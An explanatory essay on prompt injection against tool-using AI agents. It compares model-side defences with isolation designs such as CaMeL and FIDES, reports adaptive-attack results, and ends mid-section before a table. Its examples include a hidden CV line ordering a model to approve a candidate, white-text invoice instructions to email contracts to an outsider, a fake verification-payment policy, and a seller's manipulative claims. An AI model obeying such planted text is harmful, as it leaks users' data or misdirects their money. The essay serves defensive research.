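# Why separating instructions from data protects AI agents less when outside content must decide the outcome

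## The problem and the example used throughout

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software. The model itself only produces text, one small piece (a token) at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools, which are ordinary functions for jobs such as searching the web, sending an email or making a payment. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call. For a payment, the call might contain the function's name, a payee and an amount. The software around the model then runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The agent keeps reading results and choosing the next call until it finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

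Much of the text that enters the loop is untrusted content, which means text or data that someone other than the agent's user or operator may have written. Web pages, incoming emails and messages from other companies' agents are examples. Prompt injection is an attack in which text that the agent reads as data makes it act against its user's wishes. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives a simple example. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate uses a hidden line in his CV to tell the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview.

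A chatbot that falls for a prompt injection gives a bad answer, but an agent with tools may leak a record or transfer money. For this reason, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a problem of authorization. Attackers have begun to target agents that can make payments. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint found text on the open web that fully specified a PayPal transaction, with step-by-step instructions for any agent able to carry it out. Google's researchers scanned archived copies of the public web and measured a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

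### Commands and data in one channel

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces this kind of security flaw back to early payphones, where the tone that signalled a hung-up receiver travelled on the same line as the caller's voice. Anyone who could whistle at 2600 hertz into the handset could call for free.

SQL, the language programs use to query databases, had the same weakness. Suppose a program looks up a supplier by pasting whatever a visitor types into the middle of a query. If the visitor types a closing quotation mark followed by a command, the database runs that command as part of the query. Parameterized queries fix this. The program first sends the query with a blank for the supplier's name, and the database determines which operation to perform from this template alone. The program then sends the name separately. If the name contains a command, the database searches for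 a supplier with that text as its name instead of running the command.

Language models have no such first stage. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a seller's email as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. Developers put markers between the parts, and models are trained to give the parts different weight. But the markers are tokens too, and no parser enforces the difference in weight. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the difficulty to natural language itself, which lacks the kind of grammar that lets a parser tell code from values in SQL.

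David C thinks the comparison with SQL is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone without its privileges can manipulate into using them, and he thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate the problem. OpenAI took much the same view that month, writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (reported in Fortune, 2025).

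### The sensor purchase

A user asks an agent to buy 500 sensors for at most $12 each, or $6,000 in total. A supplier the user already knows has a standing quote of $11 each, or $5,500 in total. The agent can read and answer messages, place an order and pay for it.

Then the agent of a seller that nobody at the company has dealt with sends a message. (A counterpart is the other party to a transaction, or the agent acting for it.) The seller offers 500 sensors at $10.40 each, $5,200 in all, and says that they meet the required standard. The seller also says that other buyers are waiting and that the user's own purchasing department has already approved the terms.

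If everything in the message is true, the user saves $300 by accepting. If the sensors turn out to be worthless and the money can't be recovered, the user has lost $5,200 and must still buy from the known supplier. On those assumptions, the offer is worth taking only if the chance of a worthless delivery is below 300/5,500, or about 5.5%. The right choice therefore depends heavily on how far the agent should believe a stranger who wrote most of the evidence.

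A message like this can do three different things to the agent.

The seller's message contains no instructions as written, but the seller could add a line ordering the agent to disregard its price limit and send a deposit at once. A buyer's agent has no reason to take orders from a seller about its user's limits or money, so it loses nothing by ignoring the line. Most work on prompt injection addresses this kind of attack. The usual remedy is instruction-data separation, which aims to let only trusted text direct the agent and to treat all other text as material to work on.

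The counterpart's message can supply terms. The agent needs the price, the quantity and the statement about the standard to compare the offer with the $11 quote, and the purpose of the exchange is to get them from the counterpart. These terms can be false, and an equivalent of SQL's parameterized queries wouldn't prevent that even if language models had one. A parameterized query keeps a command entered in a price field from being executed, but it doesn't stop a supplier from entering $10.40 while intending to charge $14.

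Outside content can also influence the agent's judgement. The remarks about other buyers and the purchasing department are neither instructions nor terms of sale, but both make acceptance look more sensible. Either might be true, since stock does run out and purchasing departments do approve suppliers. If this department has approved the supplier, the agent ought to know. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) discuss an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The difficulty, they argue, is telling whether the approval happened, and a defence that blocked all such content would also make the agent ignore genuine approvals.

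Semantic manipulation occurs when a counterpart changes a model's decision through what a message claims, stresses or threatens, without giving the model instructions. It may be a more pressing danger than injected instructions. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and catching them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

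The three overlap. A low price is a term and also the strongest inducement in the message, and "meets the required standard" is a term the agent must take on trust unless it can check. The distinction still matters for judging defences, because nearly all of them address instructions.

### Defences inside the model

One family of defences tries to make a model recognise or resist injected instructions. These defences depend on how the agent's own model, or another model that screens the input, interprets the text.

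The method that takes the least effort is marking the text. Spotlighting uses delimiters to separate trusted text from untrusted text and adds an instruction about which to follow. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the request comes last in the model's input.

Training can also teach a model to ignore instructions in the data. In StruQ, a program places the instruction and the data in separate parts of a fixed format and deletes from the data anything that imitates the separators. The developers then fine-tune the model on examples in which the data contains an extra instruction and the correct answer ignores it. The training minimises −log p(y_w | x), where x is the input and y_w is the correct answer, which makes the correct answer more probable. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) point out that a language model has so many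 possible outputs that raising the probability of a good answer may not do much to lower that of a bad one. SecAlign therefore also shows the model y_l, the answer that obeys the injected instruction, and trains it to prefer y_w to y_l.

A classifier is a second, usually small, model that scores incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an injection. Its developers train it on harmless prompts and known attacks, without changing the agent's own model.

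The trained defences looked promising on the evidence available in 2024. In the StruQ paper, Chen and colleagues reported that every hand-written attack they tried succeeded less than 2% of the time. An attack that used the model's own gradients to search for an effective string still succeeded in 58% of cases, down from 97%. The SecAlign paper reported success rates of 0% for hand-written attacks and mostly under 10% for optimised ones.

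These figures are now out of date. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) pointed out that researchers had mostly tested such defences on fixed collections of old attacks, or with optimisation methods that weren't adapted to the defence being tested. They tested twelve published defences against attackers who could adapt. Ten of the defences were against prompt injection and two were against jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get forbidden output). Their automated attacks repeatedly propose texts, check how the defended system responds, and vary the ones that work best. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

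Most of the twelve fell to success rates above 90%:

- Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, let through more than 95%.
- Against StruQ the attack succeeded in every case tested.
- Meta SecAlign, a larger model trained with an improved version of SecAlign, went from 2% to 96%.
- Three of the four classifiers failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, 71%.
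- MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. It failed 76% of the time against an attacker who did not know how it worked, and 95% against one who did.

The original SecAlign was not among the twelve, but Narisetty and colleagues cite adaptive tests by Jia and colleagues in which attacks on it succeeded 88% of the time on one benchmark and 46% on another.

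In one successful attack, the injected text was disguised as an access policy under which the user's request first required a "credential validation", whose steps included inviting an outsider into the company's Slack workspace. Repeating the user's request afterwards does not help, because the malicious steps look like part of fulfilling it. In the sensor purchase, the equivalent would be a note that orders from new customers require a refundable verification payment.

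These results have limits. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and, for attacks on classifiers, the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. They followed each defence's own test procedure where they could, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the defences. They also grant that classifiers stop unsophisticated attacks. Still, the results show that a near-zero score on a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who adapts. More training data may not help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks made agents easier to hijack, and that a larger set of attacks may contain many repeats of the same one.

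Since then, models have become much harder to hijack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, but the success rate per attempt ranged from 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro down to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Attackers who can try repeatedly are more likely to succeed. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures from a separate test of Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where the success rate rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. A later model, Claude Opus 5, did far better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts in a general test by the security firm Gray Swan and, by Anthropic's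 own account, no successes across 129 browser scenarios.

That is real progress on injected instructions, but it carries over only partly to the sensor purchase. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the attacker's goal was always an action plainly against the user's interest, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read. They left for future work how the attacks' success rate varies when the harmful action fits the user's task more closely. In the sensor purchase, accepting an offer at $10.40 is exactly what the user sent the agent to do, provided the offer is good. A model could resist every attack in such a competition and still accept a bad offer from a persuasive seller.

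### Defences outside the model

The other family of defences is designed on the assumption that someone will eventually fool the model. Ordinary software sits between the model and its tools and controls which actions may go ahead, whatever the model has concluded. Some designs add a second model that reads the untrusted content in isolation, or an interpreter that carries out a plan written beforehand. In the simplest case, the payment software refuses any order for the sensors above $6,000, and no message from the seller can change that limit, even if it fools the model.

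A $6,000 limit does not settle whether to pay $5,200 to a stranger or $5,500 to a known supplier, since it allows both. More ambitious designs keep untrusted content from influencing what the agent does at all. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* that such systems lose much of their usefulness in tasks where the data should influence the control flow, meaning which actions run, in what order and under what conditions. The sensor purchase is such a task, because the seller's message has to help decide which supplier gets the order.

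## How isolation schemes stop outside text from choosing the agent's actions

Suppose the user did buy the 500 sensors from the new seller and now asks the agent to "send the total on this seller's invoice to our finance team". This task suits these designs because the request alone determines the agent's steps, which are to open the invoice, find the total and email it. The agent needs only the total from the invoice.

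The correct total is $5,200. But the seller has hidden a line in white text on the file's white background, instructing any AI system to email the company's supplier contracts to an outside address and to send the total there too. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads the invoice also chooses the next tool call, so the hidden line may cause the agent to send both emails.

### The dual-model pattern

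Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the agent's work between two models. The privileged planner takes the user's request, decides what to do and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted content. The quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. Willison advises assuming that it could "go rogue at any moment". A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools, stores their results and passes text to the models.

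The planner handles untrusted text only by name. With the invoice, this works as follows:

1. The controller gives the user's request to the planner.
2. The planner asks for the invoice and names the result `VAR1`. The controller opens the file and stores its text under that name, without showing the text to the planner.
3. The planner asks for the quarantined model to find the total in `VAR1`. The controller puts the invoice text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as `VAR2`.
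4. The planner writes an email to the finance team with the body "Invoice total: `VAR2`". The controller swaps the name for the stored text and sends the email.

The hidden instruction to send the contracts reaches the quarantined model in step 3 and may well mislead it. But that model can't send email, and its answer goes into `VAR2`, which the planner never reads. The planner has filled in the finance team's address itself.

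Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and worse to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner wastes the whole effort. It also relies on users not to paste untrusted text into their own requests.

An attacker may still be able to control the arguments of an action. Suppose the planner doesn't know the finance team's address and has the quarantined model look for it in an email thread. The address becomes a stored value, and the controller will send the total there even if an attacker chose it. The planner picked the right tool, so the weakness is in the data flow, meaning how values pass from what the agent reads into the arguments and conditions of its actions.

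### CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a system that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this gap. It keeps the two models, but its planner writes the whole plan in advance, and its software records where every value came from.

As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the planner receives only the user's request and trusted information such as descriptions of the tools. From these it writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice, the program could be as short as this:

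```
invoice = read_file("invoice.pdf")
total = ask_quarantined_model("Find the total due", invoice)
send_email(to=FINANCE_TEAM, body=total)
```

`FINANCE_TEAM` stands for an address that the company's developers supplied with the tool descriptions. An interpreter, also ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. At the second line, it passes the invoice to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `total`.

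The interpreter also attaches two tags to each value. Sources record where the value came from, and Readers record who may have access to it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Values from the user count as trusted, while trust in values from tools depends on the tool and sometimes on the item. For example, a calendar entry's description is trusted only if the user wrote it. A value computed from other values inherits their Sources, so `total` still counts as coming from the seller even though the quarantined model wrote it.

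| Value in the invoice plan | Where it comes from | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The choice and order of the three calls | The planner, working from the user's request | Yes |
| `FINANCE_TEAM` | The company's developers | Yes |
| `invoice` | The seller | No |
| `total`, which is also the email's body | The quarantined model, working from the invoice | No |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns either allow or deny. One policy that Nikolaou and colleagues reproduce lets the agent change a password only if the new password comes from a trusted source. A policy for the invoice email could require that the recipient's address come from a trusted source and that the recipient be permitted to read everything in the body. The developers would then have to list the finance team as a reader of suppliers'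 invoices, or the interpreter would block the email the user asked for.

The hidden line can't add an email to this plan, because the interpreter runs only the calls in the program, and the planner wrote the program before anything opened the invoice. The line can't redirect the email either, because the address comes from the developers. A worse program might have the quarantined model look for the finance team's address in the invoice. Nikolaou and colleagues work through a similar plan, in which the agent has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in a chat channel and then writes to whatever address it returns. In that case the program's structure no longer protects the recipient, but the policy still does, because the interpreter refuses to send an email to an address from an untrusted source.

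Two ideas from older computer security underlie this arrangement. The first is the reference monitor, which James Anderson described in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. It checks every attempt to use a protected resource. Programs must not be able to bypass it or tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. A language model would make a poor reference monitor because the text it checks can change how it behaves. CaMeL uses the interpreter as the reference monitor instead.

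The other idea is the capability, which in an operating system is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and grants permission to use it in particular ways. A program with a capability for one file can open only that file, so anyone who tricks the program gains very little access. CaMeL uses the word more loosely, for tags on data that the policies compare with what a tool is about to do.

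Each policy applies to one call at a time, so some sensible rules are awkward to express. "Get approval before isolating a computer from the network" concerns the order of several calls, and "close every ticket you open" concerns a future action. Nikolaou and colleagues check the entire plan against such rules before any tool runs. They wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts, and their check caught all seven. A simplified version of CaMeL that tracked only whether values were trusted caught one. They had designed the plans to fall outside what CaMeL can check, so the score measures what kind of rule CaMeL can express, not how often it fails in practice. Checking the plan in advance can't replace the interpreter, because some policies depend on facts that emerge only during the run, such as who currently has access to a shared file.

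### FIDES

A plan written in advance can't take account of anything the agent learns later, except through branches the planner included. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system they developed at Microsoft that plans one step at a time instead. Its planner reads trusted results as they arrive and then chooses the next call.

To make this safe, FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, which records whether untrusted content could have influenced it. In the simplest version there are two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. When the software combines data, the result is T only if every part is T:

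T ⊔ T = T, while T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U

A model's output likewise gets the join (written ⊔) of the labels on everything the model read. This is deliberately cautious because the software can't precisely trace which inputs affected the answer, even though a trusted instruction may be the only one that did. FIDES also labels secrecy, by listing who may read each item. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a text based on both.

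The integrity labels follow a rule that Kenneth Biba set out in 1977 to stop unreliable data from contaminating reliable data. The strict version forbids a program to read anything of lower integrity than its own level or to write to anything of higher integrity. A milder version lets the program read lower-integrity data but lowers the program's own level to match. FIDES applies the milder version to the planner's context, which is all the text the planner has read so far. If a U item enters the context, the context and every later call the planner writes become U.

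By itself, that rule would severely limit what the agent could do as soon as it opened an email. FIDES therefore checks whether each result would lower the context's label before the planner reads it. If so, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. It can do this field by field, so the planner may see an email's date but not its body.

In the invoice task, the planner starts with a trusted (T) context and asks for the invoice, and the software hides the invoice's text in a variable. The planner has a quarantined model find the total, which goes into a second variable labelled untrusted (U). The planner then writes a call that sends the second variable to the finance team. The software fills in the variable's contents only after the planner has written the call, so the call and the recipient are T and only the body is U. Finally, the software checks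 the call against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe a suitable policy for messages, which requires a trusted call and recipient but accepts an untrusted body.

The planner also has a tool for reading a variable directly. If it used this tool on the invoice, the hidden line would enter its context and might lead it to email the contracts to the outside address. But the email call would carry the label U, and the check would block it. The check would also block a legitimate email to the finance team, because it relies on the label rather than the planner's intent. The planner then receives a message about the refusal and can try something else.

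Costa and colleagues also describe a stricter policy that allows a consequential action only if the call and all its arguments are labeled trusted (T). That policy would block any email containing the total.

### What the designs guarantee

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of protection. Control-flow integrity guarantees that only actions and branches written into the trusted plan can run. Data-flow security means that untrusted content can't manipulate the arguments of those actions or the values that the plan's conditions depend on. Keeping the planner away from untrusted content provides control-flow integrity but not data-flow security, so CaMeL and FIDES also need policies.

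For CaMeL the guarantee has an exact form. Let u be the user's request, e the trusted descriptions of the tools, and P the planner. The planner produces a plan p = P(u, e). After the tools have returned the results r₁, …, rₜ, the next action is

aₜ₊₁ = p(r₁, …, rₜ)

An attacker may control some of the results but can't influence p, because the planner wrote p without reading any of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues write that untrusted data may affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but can't add new ones. The plan for the invoice has no branches, so whatever the seller writes, the agent opens one file, calls the quarantined model once and sends at most one email, to the finance team.

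FIDES does not fix the agent's plan in advance. Until the planner reads an untrusted variable, each tool call depends only on the request, the tool descriptions and trusted results. Once it reads one, the protection comes from a policy check on later calls.

The policies restrict where labelled values may go, so the protection they add depends on their quality. Foerster and colleagues note that nobody has an automatic way to derive them, and that most users aren't experts in what a given permission might expose. An agent can still have control-flow integrity without any policies, and Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their CaMeL agents that way.

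None of this makes the total correct. If the hidden line got the quarantined model to report $5,900, the interpreter would store that figure and email it to the finance team as planned. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which an agent has a fixed plan to email the day's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can't add a step, but it can rewrite the email's body however the attacker likes. In the invoice case, the seller could get the same result without an injection by printing $5,900 on the invoice. The total would carry the same label either way. If the finance team pays without checking, the company loses $700 even though the agent took only the steps the user wanted.

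A stronger property, non-interference, would rule this out by requiring that changes to the untrusted input never change the protected output. But the email to the finance team can't have this property and still be useful, since the user wants its contents to depend on the invoice. Costa and colleagues don't require non-interference for secrets for a similar reason. Under it, an agent that had read anything secret could hardly be allowed to call a tool with public effects. FIDES instead blocks the direct copying of secrets, and Costa and colleagues accept that an observer may still infer something from which actions the agent takes.

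CaMeL does not aim to prevent misleading text that triggers no action. If the user had asked for a summary of the invoice, the quarantined model could have written a false one, and the agent would have displayed it. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) point out that a summary might also repeat an embedded request to forward a file, which a human reader might then obey. They note that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final output, and propose a separate scan of it. That scan would depend on a model's judgement of the text, as did the classifiers that Nasr and colleagues defeated.

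The guarantee also depends on an accurate boundary between trusted and untrusted text, which is easy to lose when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents. One read a database of job applicants, another sent notifications, and a third coordinated them. They planted an instruction in the database. The first agent and the coordinator followed their plans correctly, but the coordinator included the applicants' details in a request to the notification agent. That agent trusted the request as if it came from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and included an email to an outside address in its plan. The agent then followed that plan and leaked the data. To prevent this, the researchers sent untrusted values between agents through a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the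 time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channel.

Errors can arise inside a single agent too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes cases in which CaMeL fails to track a secret. Its interpreter updates labels only on the branch that runs, but the fact that a branch did not run can also reveal information. These leaks concern secrecy and wouldn't let the seller add an email to the plan, but they show that a careful design can fall short of its intended guarantee. In response, the paper presents a language for writing agents, with a machine-checked proof that the language's tracking is correct.

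### Results on AgentDojo

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging app Slack. Researchers pair these with injection tasks, in which an attacker plants text in the data to make the agent do something for the attacker. Small programs check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded. The tasks are fairly short. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo contain about five tool calls on average, compared with 41 in the plans their own version of CaMeL writes for operating a computer through its screen.

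CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent. Tallam and Miller give a lower figure for CaMeL, 67%. Other groups' runs have come out lower still:

- Nikolaou and colleagues ran it without attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 others the plan simply failed to do what the user wanted.
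- *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of an adapted version of CaMeL that completed 29 of the 97 tasks. None of 629 attacks succeeded.
- On the banking tasks alone, Garby and colleagues found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number it completed.

The models and set-ups differ too much for these figures to show a trend, but the figures suggest that the performance lost to isolation depends heavily on how well the planner writes programs and how strict the policies are. The 77% figure is therefore a poor guide to how another model would perform.

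CaMeL also uses more computing than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the same task without a defence. *CapLite* (2026), which tested small models, reports 93,700 tokens per run for CaMeL and 28,000 for the undefended agent. In the same tests, 20 of 13,935 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, about 0.14%.

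Costa and colleagues tested FIDES mainly with GPT-4o, against an attack that assumes the adversary knows the agent's tools. Without a defence, 152 injections succeeded. With FIDES's policy checks switched off, 21 still succeeded, because the planner could open a hidden variable and act on its contents. With the checks on, none succeeded against either FIDES or an ordinary agent that had the same checks but no hidden variables. So the checks block the injections, and the variables are meant to let the agent complete more tasks despite the checks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

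| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of the tasks, 8 percentage points more than the ordinary agent with checks and 34 fewer than the agent with no protection. A better planner narrows the gap. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

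The score of zero deserves more confidence than the near-zero scores of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke, because it follows from a rule in ordinary software and doesn't depend on how a model reacts to a particular wording. But two choices by Costa and colleagues helped produce it. They labelled as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used, whereas a developer has to label data without knowing where attacks will appear. They also reviewed by hand the attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful, including three against FIDES with its checks on, and discounted some of them, such as attacks that altered a text without changing the agent's actions or revealing a secret. A false total on the invoice would fall into that group.

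FIDES's losses on the banking tasks were often intentional. In many of those tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. Reading the file makes the planner's context untrusted, so the check blocks the payment even if the file is legitimate.

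## Why the guarantee stops at decisions that depend on the message

The blocked banking tasks are like the sensor purchase in that nobody can say which payment is right, or whether to pay at all, until someone has read the file. The invoice task is different because the user's request already settles what the agent should do. Costa and colleagues base a definition on this difference, which helps show where the protection ends.

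### Data-independent and data-dependent tasks

In their model, a task consists of the user's request, the available tools and a set D of states that the data might be in when the agent starts. For each state d, let S(d) be the set of action sequences that would complete the task correctly. A sequence is a series of tool calls followed by a final reply to the user. Queries to the model don't count. A task is data-independent if at least one sequence is correct in every state:

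⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

If no such sequence exists, the task is data-dependent.

In Costa and colleagues' examples, a call that passes on a stored variable counts as the same call whatever the variable holds. Forwarding the top three emails to a colleague is therefore data-independent, even though the emails change from day to day. Sending a summary of them is also data-independent, because a quarantined model can write the summary into a variable. But creating a calendar event only if one of the emails asks for a meeting is data-dependent, because the correct sequence has an extra call when an email does ask for one.

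By this definition the invoice task is data-independent, because the agent takes the same steps whether the total is $5,200 or $5,900.

The sensor purchase is data-dependent. If the new seller offers genuine sensors at $10.40, the agent should order from that seller. If the same seller asks $14, above the user's $12 limit, the agent should order from the known supplier at $11. No single sequence of actions is correct in both cases.

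Data dependence is harmless when the data that decide the outcome are trusted. One of the banking tasks asks the agent to change a password if any recent transaction looks suspicious. Costa and colleagues expected their policy to block this task, but it sometimes allowed it. In those cases, the agent had read only trusted fields, such as amounts and dates, and judged a large payment suspicious without opening the subject lines, which an outsider could have written. Its context was therefore still trusted when it changed the password. The agent buying the sensor can't avoid untrusted data this way, because the price comes from the seller.

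### Why no system can satisfy both requirements

Applied to the sensor purchase, non-interference would mean that changing the seller's message never changes which order the agent places. Hold everything else fixed, and let A(m) be the order the agent places after reading message m. Non-interference then requires

A(m) = A(m′) for any two messages m and m′

Now take two honest messages. Message g offers 500 sensors at $10.40 each, and message b offers the same sensors at $14. To do its job, the agent must satisfy

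A(g) = order from the new seller
A(b) = order from the known supplier

These are different orders, so A(g) ≠ A(b), which contradicts non-interference. No system can meet both requirements.

Randomizing the decision doesn't help, because a non-interfering agent would have to accept with the same probability p whatever it read. It would wrongly turn down the $10.40 offer with probability 1 − p and wrongly accept the $14 offer with probability p. These error rates add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other.

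This argument applies equally whether the buyer is a language model, a person or a ten-line program, so neither better training nor a more careful interpreter can get around it. It also holds when the seller is honest.

The argument rules out non-interference only for the decision that the user wants the message to influence. The same agent can still refuse to email the company's contracts to an outsider, whatever any message contains, so non-interference can hold for that action. Control-flow integrity also holds, because the seller can't add a branch to the trusted plan. But the seller can influence which branch runs, and that determines who receives more than $5,000.

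### How a branch hides the seller's influence

Written as a plan for a system like CaMeL, the purchase might look like this:

```
message = read_message(NEW_SELLER)
good = ask_quarantined_model("Is this offer better than $11 each?", message)
if good:
    place_order(seller=NEW_SELLER, quantity=500, max_total=6000)
else:
    place_order(seller=KNOWN_SUPPLIER, quantity=500, max_total=6000)
```

If the user's request names both suppliers, all the arguments of both orders come from the user. As with the invoice and its total, the interpreter marks `message` and `good` as untrusted. But `good` does not appear in the order. The seller's name, the quantity and the limit are all trusted, and the planner wrote the call. A policy that accepts only trusted orders with trusted arguments would allow this order, even though a stranger's message caused it.

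Computer scientists distinguish two ways one value can influence another. In an explicit flow, the program copies a value, or something computed from it, to a new place, which is how the invoice total reaches the body of the email. In an implicit flow, the value only determines which branch runs, as `good` does here. Narisetty and colleagues trace the problem to work by Dorothy and Peter Denning in 1977 and note that a system that tracks only explicit flows necessarily misses implicit ones.

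An implicit flow can carry more than a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a plan goes through a trusted list of twenty suppliers and sets `payee` to whichever name appears in an incoming message. The name in `payee` comes from the trusted list, so it has a trusted label, but whoever wrote the message chose it.

A designer can close this gap with stricter labels. In CaMeL's strict mode, everything inside a branch also takes on the label of the branch's condition.

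| Item in the plan | Label when the system follows only explicit flows | Label when it also follows implicit flows |
|---|---|---|
| `message` | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| `good` | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| The order to the new seller | Trusted | Untrusted |
| The order to the known supplier | Trusted | Untrusted |

The labels are now accurate, but the policy blocks the order to the new seller. It also blocks the order to the known supplier, because the message determines whether that branch runs too. If the agent's choice depends on the offer, it can't buy sensors from anyone. The planner could avoid this by moving the known supplier's order out of the branch, but then that order would go ahead regardless of the offer.

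FIDES has the same limitation, although it doesn't use a written program. Its planner must read `good` to choose a supplier, but a policy that requires trusted orders then blocks the purchase. If the planner doesn't read `good`, it has no basis for the choice.

### The choices left to the designer

Four choices remain:

- **Refuse.** The agent always orders from the known supplier and ignores offers from strangers. This satisfies non-interference, and the user loses $300 whenever a stranger's offer at $10.40 is genuine.
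- **Ask someone.** The agent shows the offer to the user and waits for an answer. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL and another system, RTBAS, take this route. They warn that an attacker can then target the person's judgement, and that people who receive too many requests grow tired of checking them. The message still influences the order, but it does so through the person who reads it.
- **Endorse.** Endorsement is a deliberate decision to treat a value derived from untrusted content as fit to direct an action. The developers could decide that a yes or no from the quarantined model may settle an order. An answer that short can't carry an injected instruction to the planner, but a false yes is all a dishonest seller needs.
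- **Accept unmarked influence.** The system follows only explicit flows and runs whichever branch the message selects. The agent completes the purchase, and the labels on the order give no sign that a stranger affected it.

Under the last three, the agent can still take only the actions its developers allowed, but nothing guarantees that it takes the right one. In a paper that has not been peer reviewed, Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, call such tasks the "deepest open problem" for defences outside the model. They add that nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks a system can make secure.

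### Attack success when the request leaves more open

If this analysis is right, attacks should succeed more often when the user's request leaves more to outside content. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested this on 57 of AgentDojo's tasks, from the banking, Slack and travel settings. They sorted the tasks by hand into three groups:

- **Fully specified (17 tasks).** The request gives the action and all its details, such as a new address to put on an account. Questions that only require the agent to look something up also belong here.
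- **Parameters open (36 tasks).** The request names the action but leaves a detail to the content. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the file contains the amount and the payee.
- **Action open (4 tasks).** The request leaves the action itself to the content, as when the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list on a web page.

They tested ten defences on five models. For each injection, a separate model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) started from existing attacks, analysed why some had worked better than others and wrote a new version. It repeated this six times, receiving only each version's success rate. This attacker had less information than the one Nasr and colleagues used. An attack counted as successful if the agent took the specific action the attacker wanted, such as sending a payment to the attacker's account.

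The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. PIGuard and ProtectAI are classifiers that delete suspicious sentences, and DataFilter is a language model that removes injected instructions. The last three defences restrict the agent's actions. Progent writes rules for the agent's tool calls, DRIFT plans the agent's steps and checks departures from the plan, and ROPE checks where sensitive arguments came from.

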